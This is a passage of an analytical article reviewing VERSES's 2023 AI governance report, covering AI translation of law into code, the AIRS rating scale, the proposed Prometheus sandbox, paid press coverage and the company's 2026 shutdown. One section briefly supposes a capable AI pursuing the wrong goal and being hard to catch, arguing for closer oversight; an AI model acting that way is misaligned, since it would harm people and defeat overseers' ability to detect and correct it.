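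The test was harsh in some ways. It counted rare combinations as heavily as common ones, and some official models contained placeholders that nobody could have inferred from the law. Graus also switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5.1 is no longer among the strongest models, and newer ones would probably do better. With the best of five attempts, a third of the generated versions matched the official one completely and half agreed with it at least 90% of the time. But a user without an official version to compare against would not know which attempt was best.

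Better reasoning may not remove the remaining errors. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), Nguyen and colleagues had AI agents encode the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and traced most failures to choices of abstraction rather than faulty logic. Such a choice might be whether "people on the ground" includes the drone operator's own staff. The Maastricht students disagreed over the same kind of decision.

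Laws also change. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) cites work by Prior and colleagues in which language models were asked to merge amendments into German statutes. The models got the text exactly right in only half of the single steps, and turning the text into code would still remain to be done.

Researchers have mostly responded by keeping lawyers in the process. In *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026), a model converts one article of the GDPR into if–then rules and a program, and legal experts check and refine both. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends a similar division of labour: "LLMs translate, formal systems verify, humans adjudicate." This is a workable way to produce law as code, but it is far from automatic translation.

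### From drones to other AI

VERSES expected the approach to spread from drones to healthcare, education, finance and supply chains. Some rules in those fields resemble a height limit. A shipment of vaccines must stay within a temperature range, and a lorry driver may work only so many hours. If FF2020 had published good results on encoded flight rules, they would have been decent evidence for encoding rules like these.

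They would have shown little about AI systems that work mainly with language. A drone has a short list of possible actions, such as taking off, flying a leg, hovering and landing. Software can check each one against the rules because it is clear which action the drone is taking. Suppose an AI assistant is drafting an email to a customer about her pension. Before any encoded rule can apply, something has to decide whether the email counts as financial advice, which is often the question a court would have to answer. A shared language could record the answer and the rule that follows from it, but a person or another AI would first have to read the email and judge.

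## The rating scale, the test environment and the report's reception

"The Future of Global AI Governance" proposed the AIS International Rating System (AIRS), a scale that would rate how intelligent and how autonomous a system is and help policymakers choose a suitable form of governance. For example, a drone with a handful of possible actions needs a different kind of supervision from an assistant that writes to customers about their pensions.

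The intelligence ratings run from narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, to superintelligence, which would outdo people at almost everything. VERSES's *The Future of Global AI Governance Webinar Series* describes forms of governance that run from centralized to distributed. Sayegh placed federated governance between these two in his Geneva slides and wrote that the three differ in control, decision-making authority and trust. For drones, centralized governance might mean one city office approves every flight. Under a federated system, the city, the port and the hospital would each run their own airspace and accept one another's credentials. Under a distributed system, drones and landing pads would settle permissions among themselves.

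VERSES's public summaries name the ends of the scale but not the individual levels, and give no test for placing a system on it. VERSES also linked ratings to governance only loosely, writing of "potential corresponding governance frameworks", and Sayegh expected greater intelligence, autonomy and trust to make new ones possible. This implies that the most intelligent and most trusted systems would be under the least central control.

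### Should smarter systems have looser control?

This idea has some merit. A central office that approves every manoeuvre is slow, and if its server fails, every drone in the city stops. A drone that can judge a gust of wind for itself has less need to ask for approval. Distributed governance can also be strict, since a hospital can refuse a landing as firmly as a city office can.

But the reason to loosen control over a system is confidence in how it will behave, and intelligence only measures what it can do. A more capable system that pursues the wrong goal can cause more harm and may be harder to catch. VERSES partly allowed for this by including trust.

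Trust and intelligence do not rise together. Suppose a drone model has flown 10,000 hours without a serious accident. The operator can be 95% confident that the serious accident rate is below about one in 3,300 hours, using the statistical rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of hours flown. Showing a rate below one in a million hours would take three million hours without a serious accident. If the manufacturer then installs a much smarter control system, most of that record describes the old one. The upgrade would raise the drone's intelligence rating, but it would also give the operator good reason to watch the drone more closely for a while.

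An example from the report's own side suggests that it would be better to control AI systems through permissions for specific activities. The conference slides *The Future Of Governance in the Autonomous Age* (René, 2023) describe a hospital robot whose certificate allows it to take blood pressure in a patient's room. That permission does not depend on how clever the robot is. With a stronger AI model, the robot might also be able to recommend drugs, but the hospital would want separate evidence before allowing that. HSML can already handle permissions one activity at a time, and a single rating for the whole robot would add little.

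The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, later proposed tiered safety standards for AI that run in the opposite direction from AIRS. A system's tier depends on how many of three properties it has to a high degree. The table gives the institute's ratings of three real systems, followed by ratings of two more using the same method.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Score |
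|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins | | | High | 1 |
| GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model | | High | | 1 |
| o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model | | High | High | 2 |
| A delivery drone | High | | | 1 |
| A superintelligence that acts on its own | High | High | High | 3 |

The Institute's scale gives the superintelligence the highest possible risk score. Under AIRS, it would be the strongest candidate for distributed governance if people trusted it. The Institute's counting is crude, since it gives AlphaFold the same score as a drone that could fall on someone. Still, the Institute's scale is the safer starting point, because a system has to meet stricter standards as it becomes more powerful and does not gain freedom by default.

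Capability and autonomy can also be treated separately. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a classification in which higher capability makes more autonomy possible, but people choose how much to grant, and the risk depends on both capability and autonomy. A hospital could, for example, limit a highly capable diagnostic system to giving advice. Sayegh similarly said in the second webinar on the report that the standards let people "define how much autonomy we want to give to the agents".

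In the same webinar, the speakers moved towards favouring central control. VERSES reported a consensus that licensing is essential for technologies with global implications, and compared the task to that of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator. A central body could license powerful systems while local bodies supervised their daily use. This arrangement is sensible, but it has no obvious place on a scale from centralized to distributed.

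### Would two people give the same rating?

A rating scale is of little use if two officials rate the same drone differently. *Classifying AI Systems*, a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), tested how consistently and accurately people classify AI systems. In two rounds of a survey experiment, more than 360 people used four classification frameworks to make over 1,800 ratings. The better frameworks more than doubled the share of consistent and accurate ratings compared with the worst.

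CSET found that people were good at judging a system's impact but struggled to judge its autonomy under every framework. They did better when the autonomy levels were named "perception", "decision" and "action" than when they were named "low", "medium" and "high". Two officials might interpret "high autonomy" differently for a delivery drone, one thinking of the empty cockpit and the other of the person who chose the destination. But both would probably answer "it acts" if they were asked whether the drone only senses its surroundings, also makes decisions, or also acts on them.

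The ratings were also less consistent and accurate when people had no summary of the framework, and they varied more when a system's description left out its specific use. CSET concluded that classifying an AI system's technical characteristics takes more information than is typically available.

AIRS would face all of these difficulties. Autonomy is one of the two things it rates, and its labels "narrow" and "super-intelligence" are more like "low" and "high" than descriptions of what a system does.

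VERSES described the scale more concretely elsewhere, as a path from basic pattern recognition to causal reasoning and human-like adaptability. Sayegh's slides label generative AI "correlation" and active inference, VERSES's own method, "causation", which would put the company's agents further along that path than their competitors. An independent rating body would need a test of causal reasoning that any kind of AI could take. Language models might do well on it, since the Future of Life Institute already credited o3 with human-level reasoning.

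### The Prometheus Project

The report ended with a call for a place to test its ideas. VERSES, the Foundation and Dentons announced the Prometheus Project, a global regulatory sandbox that would run simulations on the Spatial Web standards. They named it after the Titan of Greek myth, whose name means "forethought".

HackerNoon gives the fullest account of how the sandbox would work. Governments, technology developers and researchers would deploy new technology there, evaluate the results and repeat the process. They would learn how the technology could comply with existing rules and where the rules needed to change.

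The wind limit for drones suits this kind of testing. A city could simulate a month of deliveries along the river with a limit of 10 metres per second, then run the same month with a limit of 9. Late deliveries might rise from 2% to 6% while near-collisions fall from five to four. Officials and delivery companies could then argue over those figures before any real drone flew.

In the second webinar, René defended simulation by saying that mistakes would happen in the simulated world instead of the real one, and that simulations could range from local to global. He added that people would need "tools that operate on the standards", which VERSES was building, though he said anyone could. Relying on such tools would have limited what anyone could learn from the sandbox. Simulations built on HSML can show how a rule works in HSML, but a government deciding whether to adopt the language would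 also want to see it compared with other formats.

The EU's AI Act requires sandboxes too, and these have legal force. Each member state must set up at least one, alone or with other states. A company agrees a plan with the national authority, then develops or tests its system under supervision for a limited time, sometimes in real conditions. At the end, the authority gives the company a report, which it can use as evidence that it complies with the Act. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the Act but remains liable for any damage it causes.

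Prometheus was meant to be global, unlike the EU's sandboxes. But VERSES called it a public-private initiative without naming a public partner, and did not explain what a company would gain by passing its tests. A regulator that could offer an exemption or accept the results as evidence would have given companies a much better reason to take part.

Under the EU AI Act, member states originally had until August 2026 to have a sandbox running. That date may no longer apply, because Brookings reports that the EU has since finalised the Digital Omnibus, a package that defers parts of the Act.

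There is no sign that Prometheus ever ran. A web search found no participants, results or later announcements, although it could have missed a small private trial. René's own slides list a "Proposal for Global Regulatory Sandbox", and "proposal" seems more accurate than the "formation" that VERSES announced.

### Who took notice?

The report's partners handled much of its publicity. They held two webinars with the same four speakers: René and Sayegh from VERSES, Percivall from the Foundation and Stockburger from Dentons. In the first, Stockburger was much warmer about standards than in the cautious quotation VERSES published when it released the report. He compared them to the international grounding standards that made electricity safer, and called this "the building block upon which future regulation can be built". The comparison is good, but electrical standards also owe much of their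 effect to governments that wrote them into building rules and sent inspectors.

Sayegh and René both presented the proposals to standards specialists, Sayegh in Geneva and René at a 2023 conference of ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. Speaking at such events does not imply that the hosts agree. René's title slide lists him as both chief executive of VERSES and executive director of the Foundation, so he held both posts in the year the report came out.

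Some of the press coverage was advertising. The Deep Dive's *Verses Proposes Regulatory Path For AI In New Report*, which previewed the June version, is labeled as sponsored content. VERSES was a client of the outlet's parent company, which also held VERSES shares. Barchart's *This Is Why Global Governments Are Scrambling to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* repeats much of the July announcement and presents VERSES, alongside Microsoft, Nvidia, Apple and Alphabet, as likely to be involved in governing AI. According to a disclaimer at the end, VERSES paid a marketing firm $3,500 for the promotion.

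Other coverage came from the investment press and enthusiasts. *VERSES, DENTONS US and Spatial Web Foundation Collaborate Over AI Industry Report* (Lahiri, 2023) gave investors a short summary, labelled "exclusive", on the day of publication. HackerNoon's article is much longer and explains the argument in some detail, but it presents the drone results as fact. In December, *The Spatial Web as OVN infrastructure?* (Sandgren, 2023), a page with six recorded views, recommended an "excellent seminar" by the three partners to an online group interested in open networks.

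Web searches found no independent assessment of the report by a government or anyone else. The searches did not cover scholarly databases, so academic citations may exist. The lack of reviews is weak evidence against the report's argument, because policymakers in late 2023 were already dealing with an American executive order, a British summit and a G7 code of conduct. The sign-up form for the full report probably also put off some readers.

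### The end of VERSES's AI work

VERSES cited personal reasons when it announced on 10 February 2026 that René and Mapes had resigned. René stepped down as chief executive and left the board. His interim successor, David Scott, planned to raise revenue quickly, starting with financial services.

Four months later, Scott said the company had already faced "extreme liquidity constraints" when he took over. He had looked for investors, a merger partner and buyers for its assets, but could not close a deal. On 18 June, VERSES announced that it would end all its AI operations and that Friston had resigned as chief scientist. The president and the chief technology officer also resigned after disagreements with the board over issues including unpaid wages.

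The next day the company's Canadian stock exchange suspended trading in its shares and began a 90-day review of whether to delist them (Stockwatch, *Verses AI suspended by Cboe*, 2026). At its last share price, VERSES was worth about C$3.7 million.

VERSES did not mention the Spatial Web Foundation in either announcement, so neither shows whether René still had a role there. LA SIGGRAPH, the Los Angeles chapter of a computer graphics association, names Mapes as the Foundation's founder and director in a candidate profile, *Dan Mapes for 2026 Vice-Chair*. The profile is undated, so it does not show whether the Foundation has remained active since VERSES stopped its AI work.

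The company's collapse was not a test of machine-readable law. VERSES blamed a shortage of capital, market conditions, the state of its product and the time it would take to earn revenue. Any of these could make a company fail even if its idea was sound, and the IEEE standard remains available to others. But VERSES was the main company building products on that standard, and someone else would now have to pay engineers to do it.
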